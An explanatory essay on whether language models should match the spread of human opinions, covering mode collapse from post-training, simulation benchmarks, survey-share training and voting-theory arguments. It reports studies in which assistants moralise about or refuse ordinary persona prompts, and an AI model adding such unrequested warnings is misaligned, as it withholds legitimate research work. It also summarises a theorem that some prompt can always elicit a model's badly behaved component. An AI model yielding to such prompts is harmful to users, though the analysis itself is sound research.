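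| Training | A / B / C (%) | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 / 30 / 15 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 for A, β = 1 | 77 / 15 / 8 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Reward of 1 for A, β = 0.5 | 90 / 7 / 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Familiarity bonus only, power 3 | 85 / 14 / 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Reward of 1 for C, β = 0.5 | 28 / 15 / 57 | 1.39 | 0.42 |

Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives the same few answers most of the time, as in the third and fourth rows. The bottom row has almost the same entropy as the town but is the furthest from the town's opinions, because rewarding an unpopular answer can reverse a majority without narrowing the spread of answers.

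### Matched pairs on multiple-choice questions

Researchers study the effects of post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant its developers made from it. The 2024 roadmap that defined distributional pluralism included an early test of this kind, with models from the Llama, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families. The test used questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-item personality questionnaire, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, where 0 means identical. On the American answers, post-training increased the distance from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The base model's answers were closer to people's in every comparison except GPT-3's on the personality questionnaire.

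This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base models could have scored better than the assistants without any information about opinion in the three countries tested (the United States, Japan and Germany). Base models at the time typically produced a nearly even spread over the answer letters, which is a fairly safe guess about any divided population.

SimBench reduces this problem by measuring how much a model improves on an even spread. It combines 20 datasets, which range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles. For a single question, the score is

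S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where TVD is total variation distance, P is people's answers, Q is the model's, and U is an even spread. (The benchmark replaces the denominator with its average over the dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.) A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. On the library question alone, a model that always answers A would score about −108.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. Where nearly everyone agreed, instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied (a correlation of −0.942) and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores. The library question's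 normalised entropy is 0.89, and on questions like this we should expect an assistant to do worse than its base model.

On average, though, instruction tuning helped. Hu and colleagues estimate that it lowered scores by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' output but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably through better instruction-following. The larger assistants scored well above their base versions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rose from 13.3 to 27.6. The best base model scored 15.9, and the best assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Among small models, the base versions tended to score higher, and the assistant version of OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4.

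The researchers had the base models answer the questions and read their probabilities for the answer letters. They asked the assistants instead to state what percentage of a group would give each answer, because assistants are more accurate that way. If the researchers had used the assistants' own probabilities too, the assistants would have scored lower, and the loss from post-training would probably have looked larger.

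The decline with entropy doesn't show that the base models can predict how people divide, either. A model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0 on every question. A model that guesses confidently does better than that when people agree and worse when they don't, so comparing the two would produce much the same downward slope. The crossing point near 0.8 is good evidence that assistants are overconfident about divisive questions, but the base models may do better on those questions only because they spread their answers more evenly.

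Further training doesn't have to reduce variety. The Centaur models are versions of Llama that other researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues compared one of them with its base model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found that it improved on the base model and kept its ability to match divided answers. It still scored only 8.5, about half as much as the ordinary assistant version, which did better where people agree. Centaur was trained on answers from people who disagreed with one another, and the log loss rewarded it for reproducing that disagreement.

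### Variety in the answers models write

A model can have plausible letter probabilities and still write the same thing every time. Liu had the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B answer each of 200 questions ten times. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Software grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. On average, the base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups and the assistant's into 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

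Those figures come from short answers. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the assistant averaged 3.02 groups with a 40-token limit on answers and 8.30 with a 200-token limit. Part of the increase comes from grouping answers by spelling, since two long answers can say the same thing in different words. When Liu used embeddings to group answers by meaning on the full set of 790 questions, all ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group on 79% of the questions.

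Qwen3-14B is also an extreme case. The assistant versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 7.87 and 7.27 groups on the same 200 questions. For two other model families, Liu could test each stage of post-training separately:

| Stage | Mistral-7B to Zephyr | Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.28 | 9.46 |
| After example answers | 8.63 | 9.02 |
| After preference training | 8.01 | 9.31 |

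Zephyr's preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and aims for the same p* without a separate reward model. Tulu 3 combined DPO with rewards for answers that software can check. Liu names DPO as the main cause of the collapse, and DPO did increase the share of questions with only one group of answers more than training on example answers did. But the two stages reduced Zephyr's average number of groups by about the same amount, and Tulu 3 regained most of its variety in the last stage. The choice of data and rewards seems to matter at least as much as whether a developer uses preference training.

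**More varied answers don't always mean more varied people.** The section on prompts compared a town of drivers and bus riders with one where everyone tosses the same slightly unfair coin. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested for this difference using word-colour associations. In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". If everyone shares the same vague idea of the colour of obligation, one person's two choices should differ about as much as two people's choices do, but if people have different ideas, each person's choices should be closer together than that. The paper measured how far each population was from having one shared idea, and real people scored 15.82.

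They ran the same test on simulated people, along with a second one on whether people have the same concept of an animal or a politician. No model was as diverse as people on these measures, even with personas or a higher temperature. Models with preference training were generally less diverse than similar models without it. The comparison provides little evidence about base models, because four of the five pairs compared two fine-tuned models, and only Llama 2 was tested in its base form. All the models had 7 billion parameters. But the comparison does separate preference training from learning to follow instructions. It also suggests that raising the temperature is a poor remedy because random noise makes each simulated person less consistent without giving anyone a different point of view.

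### What assistants leave out, and what they do better

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. Each prompt described a person and an attitude, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, and asked for that person's opinion of the group. Each model completed 450 of these prompts, and GPT-4o classified the responses.

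About 1% of the base models' replies moralised about the opinion in the prompt, compared with about 40% of the assistants' replies to the same text. One assistant praised a character for appreciating Asian people, then warned that generalising could perpetuate stereotypes. Under one of the simpler prompts, two thirds of the assistants' replies revealed that an AI was speaking. Nearly a quarter still did when the prompt told the assistants not to respond as an AI assistant, but refusals became more common as the prompts gave more instructions.

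Even with the fuller instructions, only about 9% of the assistants' replies contained anything negative about the group, compared with a third of the base models' replies. A third of the prompts had specified dislike, so the base models' rate roughly matched the prompts. In the reward formula, the effect of post-training is equivalent to multiplying the odds of a negative reply by about 0.2. The assistants' opinions also matched the attitude in the prompt less often than the base models' did, by nearly 20 percentage points.

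The gaps also appeared on subjects that aren't sensitive. Some of the largest differences in willingness to give an opinion came from prompts about people with a particular favourite colour, which the researchers had included as a harmless control. On prompts about political parties, the two kinds of model were about equally likely to give an opinion and to match the prompt. In SimBench, even the best assistants often did worse than an even spread of answers would on datasets about Machiavellian attitudes and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suspect this is a result of safety training, but the assistants also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which is harder to attribute to safety training.

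Lyman and colleagues' second experiment compared the models with people. It repeated the test in which GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, using personas based on 1,322 survey respondents. This time almost no model refused. The assistants generally followed the instructions better. Most stopped after four words, while most of the base models kept writing. Llama 3 8B, for example, repeated sentences about the person's background until it reached the length limit. The researchers dropped one pair, Gemma 2 9B, because both versions failed the task so often.

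The assistants' lists were also closer to people's in some ways. They mentioned social groups less often than the base models' lists did, as people's lists did. The simulated writer's party was easier to guess, and in every pair but one, the assistant's rate of correct guesses was closer than the base model's to the rate for real writers. The base models were too negative in tone and the assistants too positive. The assistants used even fewer extreme words than the base models, which moved their lists further from people's. People and base models both described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and post-training removed most of that difference. A company might reasonably want a chatbot to treat the parties evenly, but a researcher who used these lists to study American attitudes would miss a real difference in how people describe the parties.

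Assistants also seem better than base models at playing unusual people. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, a topic on which demographics should matter little, the assistants were slightly more likely to give an opinion and to keep it consistent with the prompt. The researchers connect this with earlier work in which base models struggled with personas whose views don't fit their background. A base model may treat an odd combination of traits as weak evidence for an unusual person and drift towards a more common one, whereas an assistant has learned to follow the prompt even when the result is improbable.

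### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the variety lost in post-training was not useful. Base models go off topic, repeat themselves and break off into other documents, and measures of diversity count all of this as variety. Lake and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss to post-training removing such faults, and much of the rest to assistants combining material from several possible answers into one.

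For the library question, a base model might write ten posts, with five arguing for Sunday opening, two against it and three for a compromise. An assistant might write ten nearly identical essays that each set out all three positions. The essays vary much less, but a reader learns more about the town's disagreement from one essay than from one post. Lake and colleagues found that assistants' responses were less diverse but contained more relevant information, according to Lyman and colleagues' summary.

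This explanation fits Liu's factual questions fairly well. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one assistant said ten times, in slightly different words, that they pass harmlessly through the digestive system. More varied answers wouldn't help anyone who wants health advice, but they might help a researcher who wants to simulate a crowd, because some people do believe odd things about watermelon seeds and the simulation should include their mistakes.

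Merging can't explain the losses when each answer has room for only one view. A simulated person in the colour test chooses one colour, and a four-word description of Republicans can't also present the opposing case. Quality control also doesn't explain why assistants were so much less likely to express a dislike that the prompt had explicitly given them, since those replies would have been on topic and easy to read. Lake and colleagues' account therefore works best for long, informative answers and much less well for simulated respondents.

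### Are assistants to blame for failed simulations?

Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulated users comes from telling an assistant to play a user, not from a limit of language models in general.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models wrote a person's next turn in Reddit threads, two collections of chatbot logs, and two sets of dialogues in which people plan or book something. On Reddit and the chatbot logs, the researchers compared real and simulated turns using MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections contain similar kinds of text in similar proportions. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, while the post-trained models scored lower by widely varying amounts.

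The effect on probabilities also varied between models. Kang's Reddit figures imply that the base version of Qwen3-14B gave the tokens in people's real replies an average probability of about 7.5% (geometric mean), while the post-trained version gave them 1.2%. For Mistral-Small-24B, the average fell only from 9.3% to 7.4%. The base models gave lower per-token probabilities to their own replies than to people's, so their writing was, if anything, too random.

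In one travel-planning dialogue, the user has a private list of wishes that includes outdoor seating, and the other speaker opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model both replied that they were all right. The assistant said it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, preferably places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions. Assistants stated an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The true gap is probably smaller, because assistants copied the wording of their lists while base models paraphrased, so the annotating model could detect the assistants' preferences more easily.

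The researchers classified each turn in the booking dialogues by its purpose, such as giving information or making a request. Unlike in the other results, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people's mix of purposes better than its base version did. In the Qwen3 and Mistral pairs, the base model was slightly closer. Qwen3's base model had a clearer lead when the researchers compared sequences of two or three turns.

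The evidence for Kang's claim is good on tone and variety, but weaker on whether the simulation gives views to the right people. A high MAUVE score shows that simulated Reddit comments resemble real ones as a group, but the score would stay the same if the simulation gave parents' opinions to people without children. The base models may also have been trained on the Reddit threads and published chatbot logs, which would make people's replies easier to predict.

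Kang and colleagues go further in the newer paper, saying that low diversity, bias, sycophancy and "alienness" (behaving in ways no person would) are expected consequences of post-training that base models don't share. They also give reasons to doubt this. They report that base models inherit the biases of web text, and that their answers to personality questionnaires show stronger correlations between traits than people's do, the same kind of exaggeration the previous section found in assistants. Base models' broad knowledge also makes it hard for them to imitate an uninformed person, although Kang and colleagues report that they make many typical human errors, less often than people do.

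The claim also doesn't explain why base models prefer the letter A, or why they match older people's opinions poorly even with a full life story in the prompt. The most direct test would be to rerun the studies of caricature and flattening on matched pairs of base and post-trained models, with prompts suited to each model. Lyman and colleagues' word lists come closest to this test, and neither kind of model did better overall.

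Kang and colleagues call their solution a tandem model: a base model writes several candidate replies, and an assistant picks one but cannot edit it. Its MAUVE scores were almost the same as the base models', and it matched the order of purposes in the booking dialogues better than any single model did. The tandem model may do so little damage because choosing among eight drafts can make a given reply at most eight times as likely as before, whereas under the reward formula, training can multiply an answer's probability by any amount.

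## Should a model match the whole distribution?

The most direct way to align a model of many authors is to keep all the voices and check that each one turns up as often as it should. This is distributional pluralism, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, and g is the group of people whose opinions count. The left side is how often the model gives that answer, and the right side is how often members of the group do. The right side is always an estimate because it comes from questioning only some of the group's members.

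A model can match a population overall without matching the groups within it. Suppose 80% of one half of a population and 20% of the other half favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two rates still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%. The total variation distance between its predicted answers and the real ones is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each half.

### The case for matching

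If a model always tells the library town "every Sunday", the 45% who disagree never see their view in an answer. This matters more than it would if the model were just another resident, because it may be answering the same question for millions of people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), whose *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* introduced the term, object that ordinary preference training treats disagreement as noise around an average. They think AI systems should reflect human diversity because people value it and because encountering other views improves deliberation.

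Matching is also more stable than picking a winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two nearly tied answers. Reward training with no penalty for leaving the starting model gives all the probability to whichever answer is slightly ahead. If a few people change their minds, the model switches from always giving one answer to always giving the other. A model that matches the share of people who prefer each answer would change its probabilities by a fraction of a percentage point.

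Another attraction is that outsiders can check whether a model meets the target. Anyone with the survey data can test whether it matches US adults, which is easier than testing whether it is "balanced". Sorensen and colleagues admit that this works only where the data exist. For many open-ended requests, nobody knows how often people would give each response.

The best argument for matching the whole distribution is that simulation requires it. A researcher who wants to forecast the vote on a ballot measure, or try out a questionnaire before paying for real respondents, needs minority answers to appear in the right proportions. A model that gave only the best-supported answer would predict a unanimous vote. Most of the objections below have little force for simulation, because nobody takes a simulated respondent's answer as advice.

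### Training on survey shares

The simplest method is to pretrain on more text from the target population, since the log loss already rewards a model for learning how often people in that population write each thing. A more precise method is to use the share of survey respondents who gave each answer as the training target. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) does this with Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small assistant model. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but it weights each answer by its share in the survey instead of by how often people post it.

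Jo trained the model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, used 15% to choose the best version, and tested it on the rest. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the test questions afterwards. Adjusting the temperature once for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey result in advance.

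The training also carried over between subjects. Jo sorted a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics, trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others. The answers moved closer to people's in all but one combination. Some of the largest gains were on trust in institutions, after training on politics or COVID-19. Those topics are closely related, so we can't assume similar gains on a subject unrelated to the training questions.

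Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books (49 of 100 respondents said magazines and 43 said newspapers). On unseen questions, training reduced the average total variation distance by about 7 points, to 0.67. For about 20% of the questions, the model still produced no answer that any respondent had given, down from 30%. Training also made the model break off about a third of its short stories early and tell jokes without the punchline. A larger model might do better, but a developer who trains on short survey answers should check how the training affects the model's other writing.

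Ordinary preference data can't replace the survey. Raters usually say which of two answers they prefer, and Kim and colleagues show that such comparisons don't determine how many people put each answer first. Suppose half the people in one town rank the library options every, some, never, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half rank them some, every, never, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison between two options splits 50/50 in both towns, yet "every Sunday" is the first choice of half the first town and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues' method therefore computes the range of shares that could have produced the comparisons and builds its answers from that range.

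### Prompting towards a population

A developer often has no survey on the question at hand. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate the distribution without one, using only prompts and public population statistics. Their method has these steps:

1. A model picks the characteristics that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and education, religion and ethnicity may.
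2. Software lists every combination of these characteristics and estimates its share of the country by multiplying the separate shares together. A model then removes implausible combinations.
3. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A model predicts a spread of answers for each perspective. The method averages these within each group, then across groups.

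The researchers tested this on 28,763 pairs of countries and questions from GlobalOpinionQA, covering 131 countries. They ran it with four assistant models, and also on a subset about health and the environment. They mainly compared it with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities. Demographic Pluralism's Jensen-Shannon distance from people's answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's.

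A second comparison included a method by Cao and colleagues that, like Jo's, trains on survey shares. All the methods faced questions that the training had not covered:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the country only | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Trained on survey shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
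| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Training on survey shares produced both the best and the worst result in the table, so Jo's success with one small model and one country's surveys may not be typical. Prompting was more consistent, but it never came as close as the best trained model.

Of all the steps, writing several perspectives per group mattered most on the full set of questions. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, cutting them to one raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31, as we'd expect if a single persona hides the differences within its group. Wu and colleagues also compared the simulated groups with real respondents who had the same characteristics. Several perspectives helped there too (0.27, against 0.38 with one), so the better national totals weren't just the result of errors cancelling out.

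Although the method aims at proportions, giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, apparently because the predictions for large groups tended to be worse. But equal weights depend on how somebody draws the groups, since splitting a group in two doubles its influence. Wu and colleagues don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. They also warn that the personas may carry stereotypes, that the plausibility check may delete real minorities, and that the output should not replace surveys or consultation.

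### Whose opinions should it match?

All of these methods need a population to aim at. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list the people with a stake in a model. They include those whose writing went into it, the workers who label data and rate answers, the developers, the users, and people whom the model affects although they never use it. On the library question, four such groups might answer like this:

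| Population | A / B / C (%) |
|---|---|
| Authors of the training text, where opponents post four times as often | 38 / 21 / 41 |
| Residents of the town | 55 / 30 / 15 |
| Users of the chatbot, two thirds of them parents | 63 / 25 / 12 |
| Library staff, who would work the Sundays | 10 / 30 / 60 |

By default, training fits a base model to the whole population of authors. This is hard to defend because it weights people by how much they post, and many of them don't know they are in the data.

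Counting each resident once is fairer, and surveys often make it possible. It suits questions that a town or country decides together. But the developers of a chatbot with users worldwide still have to choose a country, and the chatbot's answers about the death penalty would depend on that choice.

Users have a claim to be represented because they receive the answers. But if a model that matched its users' opinions became popular with students, it would start to give students' opinions to everybody else.

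The people with the most at stake may not be in any of these groups. When a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, the notes also affect patients, carers, insurers and hospital managers. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for deciding which of these indirect stakeholders to put first, and who they are changes with every question.

Better statistics can measure how far a model's answers are from those of residents or staff, but they can't determine whether staff opinions should count for more on the hours staff would have to work.

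### Common answers and right answers

Suppose 70% of people know that antibiotics don't kill viruses and 30% believe they do. A model that gave each answer in the same proportion would accurately reflect what people believe, but it would misinform about 300 of every 1,000 people who asked it whether antibiotics kill viruses.

The wisdom of crowds shows that many people's answers can be good evidence of the truth, but matching the distribution of those answers is a poor use of that evidence. If people split 70/30 on a question and the majority is right, a model that matches the split is right 70% of the time, while one that always gives the majority's answer is right every time.

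Training on opinions may also make a model worse at facts. After Jo trained the model on OpinionQA, it became less accurate and less certain in nearly all of 15 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects this happened because both use lettered answers, and the training had taught the model to divide its probability among the letters. The *Family Feud* training, which didn't use letters, improved the MMLU scores.

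Suppose 30% of people say it is wrong to eat meat, a contested moral question. Popularity doesn't settle this either. Majorities have accepted slavery, and a 30% share of opinion isn't a 30% chance that eating meat is wrong. But leaving out the minority here would remove a position that careful people hold and that no test can show to be mistaken, whereas in the antibiotics case it would remove an error. The argument for matching the distribution on moral questions is therefore about fairness to the people who hold each view, and it gives us no reason to think that any particular sampled answer is right.

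### Drawing a ballot from a hat

A model that matches the whole distribution works like a voting rule known as random dictatorship. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes this rule, in which everyone's ballot goes into a hat, one is drawn, and its first choice is adopted, so an answer with 15% support wins 15% of the time.

Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule. Suppose 45% of a town wants the library open every Sunday, 40% some Sundays and 15% never. In an ordinary vote, "every Sunday" wins. If the 15% would rather have some Sundays than all of them, they can get that by falsely naming "some Sundays" as their first choice, which then wins with 55%. When the town draws one ballot from a hat instead, a false ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and then the liar gets a second choice instead of a first.

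Gibbard proved that hardly any other rule has this property. Suppose voters rank at least three options, can never gain by lying, and never end up with an option that everybody ranks below another. Then the rule must choose a voter by lottery and pick that voter's top option.

People who rate a model's answers can also exaggerate. According to Kim and colleagues, under random dictatorship a group that makes up 15% of the population cannot raise its favourite above 15% of the answers by misreporting its preferences. The two standard preference-learning methods they examined have no such limit.

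A developer wouldn't need to run a real lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that one model with randomized answers can give every person the same expected benefit as the lottery, or as close to it as we like. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a fixed set of features of the answers.

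Gibbard, however, introduced the hat as an "unattractive" example and called the whole family of such rules "grossly defective" for making community decisions. One defect is that how much people care doesn't affect the result. Suppose an answer benefits 90 people by 1 point each and harms 10 people by 100 points each. It wins 90% of the time, although it does a net 910 points of harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly the rule can do in such cases.

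They found much smaller losses in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. For chatbot responses, some of the 2,387 raters were still worse off than if the model had chosen by tossing a coin. Setting a minimum for everyone's welfare removed the harm below that level but lowered average welfare.

Drawing from the hat also takes no account of second choices. If everybody would accept "some Sundays" but nobody ranks it first, it never wins. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that, in a standard model of noisy voting with *n* options, the best option can be worth nearly *n* times the rule's average result, or nearly ten times with ten options.

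For a chatbot, the most serious objection to matching the whole distribution is its effect on the individual user. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) defends random dictatorship on the grounds that everyone has a chance and, if the group repeats the draw, everyone eventually gets a turn. But a woman who asks whether to move her father into a care home may ask only once. If she draws a view that 10% of people hold, it doesn't help her that most other users would have received different advice. She probably also doesn't know that the answer was drawn at random, and would take it as the model's best judgement.

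Gibbard's community also has to adopt exactly one option, and a lottery can be a fair way to settle a choice that people can't divide. A chatbot rarely has to pick just one option, because it can describe several in one reply, so it usually doesn't need a lottery.

### One malicious author in a thousand

Suppose the model matches its population perfectly, and one answer in a thousand would come from somebody who wants to do harm. If users make a million requests, about a thousand of those requests will get such an answer. If the rate were one in a million instead, the chance of at least one such answer would still be about 63%.

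Deleting the malicious author and rescaling the rest barely changes the usual measures of fit. The total variation distance, for example, changes by at most 0.001. A developer who could identify that author could therefore remove them and lose almost no accuracy on ordinary requests.

However, one in a thousand is only the author's weight before anyone writes a prompt, and a prompt can raise it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a general result about this. They assume that we can write the model's output as a mixture

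P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ is a better behaved part, and α is greater than zero. They also assume that P₋ behaves badly on average whatever text comes before it, and that the two parts stay distinguishable as the text gets longer. Under these assumptions, some prompt exists that makes the whole model behave, on average, almost as badly as P₋ alone. This holds however small α is. Making α smaller lengthens the prompt that their proof guarantees, but only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/α. The result no longer applies if training removes the bad part completely.

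The reason is the same as in the town forum, where enough evidence could overcome any starting odds except zero. A model that matches a population with malicious members is meant to keep α above zero. Reward training doesn't bring α to zero either, since it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), which is never zero for a finite reward. The theorem is therefore a problem for most alignment methods, and distribution matching is worse off mainly because it isn't designed to reduce α.

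The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, not that an ordinary user will write one. Real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, and nobody can separate one into P₋ and P₊. In experiments with Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained model as a stand-in for the bad part, and the results broadly fitted the theory. The theorem still applies if a service generates several answers and picks the best-behaved one, but it doesn't cover separate safeguards that block a request or suspend an account.

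### Limiting the match to reasonable disagreement

To address both the antibiotics problem and the malicious author, Sorensen and colleagues suggest matching the population only within a window of reasonable answers. The model gives zero probability to answers outside the window and rescales the rest. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for example for safety.

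This would preserve much of the target. The model would state facts plainly, refuse to speak for the malicious author, and reserve varied answers for questions like library hours. But the choice of which answers count as reasonable would matter at least as much as the distribution over them. If an answer needs 10% support to count as reasonable, the library shares stay at 55/30/15. If it needs 20%, "never" is excluded and the shares become 65/35. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides whether the model represents the view of about one resident in seven.

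A threshold can't separate error from disagreement either, because the false belief about antibiotics would pass both of these tests with 30%. Experts could exclude it, but they would need to judge an enormous number of questions, and somebody would have to choose the experts. Sorensen and colleagues note that if the window is too wide, the model may present a settled question as an open one.

The window also applies to answers, while Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about the parts of the model that produce them. Excluding an answer doesn't remove the simulated author who would have given it, and the model may still write the next paragraph as that author.

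Developers will draw the line by default, since they train the model. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that how a society makes collective choices may matter more for its stability than getting one AI system to represent many views. On that account, residents might accept a window that excluded their opinion if they had some say in drawing it, but resent the same window if a company simply announced it. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat who should decide as a question for governance, but they point out that in ordinary preference training, whoever recruits the raters already decides how much each kind of person counts.

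## Should a model give the most common answer?

A model that always gave the most common answer would answer "no" to everyone who asked whether antibiotics kill viruses, and it would never give an answer that only one malicious author in a thousand would write. Giving the most common answer works less well when people disagree for reasons other than error, and when an answer is longer than a few words.

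### When a crowd is more reliable than its members

Suppose each person in a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. In a group of three, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. The chance rises to 68.3% with five people and about 98% with 101.

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that people are right or wrong independently of one another, and that everyone has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

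With more than two options, the most common answer can be right even when most people are wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension in which each person only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. If 30% of people know the answer and the rest divide evenly among seven mistakes, each mistake gets 10%, and in a large crowd the right answer almost certainly gets the most votes. If a base model has learned these shares, its most probable answer is the crowd's most common one.

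Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. People who have never met can make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence is sound on 90% of questions, and each person is right 65% of the time on those. On the other 10%, the evidence is misleading, and each person is right only 15% of the time. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large crowd is right only about 90% of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups can be more reliable under realistic assumptions, but that huge groups are not infallible.

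People who write web text share a lot of evidence and copy from one another. An answer's frequency in that text also depends on the number of posts rather than the number of people. In the library example, "never" became the most common answer because its supporters posted four times as often.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could benefit from this kind of vote. They trained small networks to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

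The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable continuation. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, and the network capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at all.

The paper proves that if every author is equally likely to have written each example, a perfect predictor sampled at its own probabilities scores the average of its authors' scores, which can't exceed the best author's. Lowering the temperature far enough lets the model beat the best author if and only if its most probable answers score higher than that author does. This condition holds for a single author who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, and for several authors with different strengths.

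Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but picks at random among ten moves, including the best one, in endgames, while another does the reverse. Over equal numbers of openings and endgames, each finds the best move 55% of the time, and so does a model that samples from their mixture. But in every position the best move has 55% of the mixture's probability and each alternative has 5%, so a model that picks the most probable move always plays the best one.

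Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network failed because its training games were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but a 1500 player may not resemble a 2000 player who does. Moves in common positions did vary less in the games with the higher rating cap, but this is only indirect evidence, because moves would also vary less if better players agreed on good moves.

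*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks that learned from stronger but slower teachers and play at up to human master strength with almost no searching ahead. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found that choosing a good author worked better than pooling several. Fine-tuning a general chess model on one grandmaster's games improved its play, whichever of the tested grandmasters was used. A system that switched between these fine-tuned models according to the position also beat one that averaged their weights.

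The crowd effect held up in a more controlled test. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts who each had about 20% of them right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from these experts. The model got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

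The simulated experts' false beliefs were random, so the experts rarely made the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and that the vote fails when they do. A model can still outperform its authors if people write mostly about what they know, because the text on each subject then comes mainly from those who understand it.

### Disagreement that isn't error

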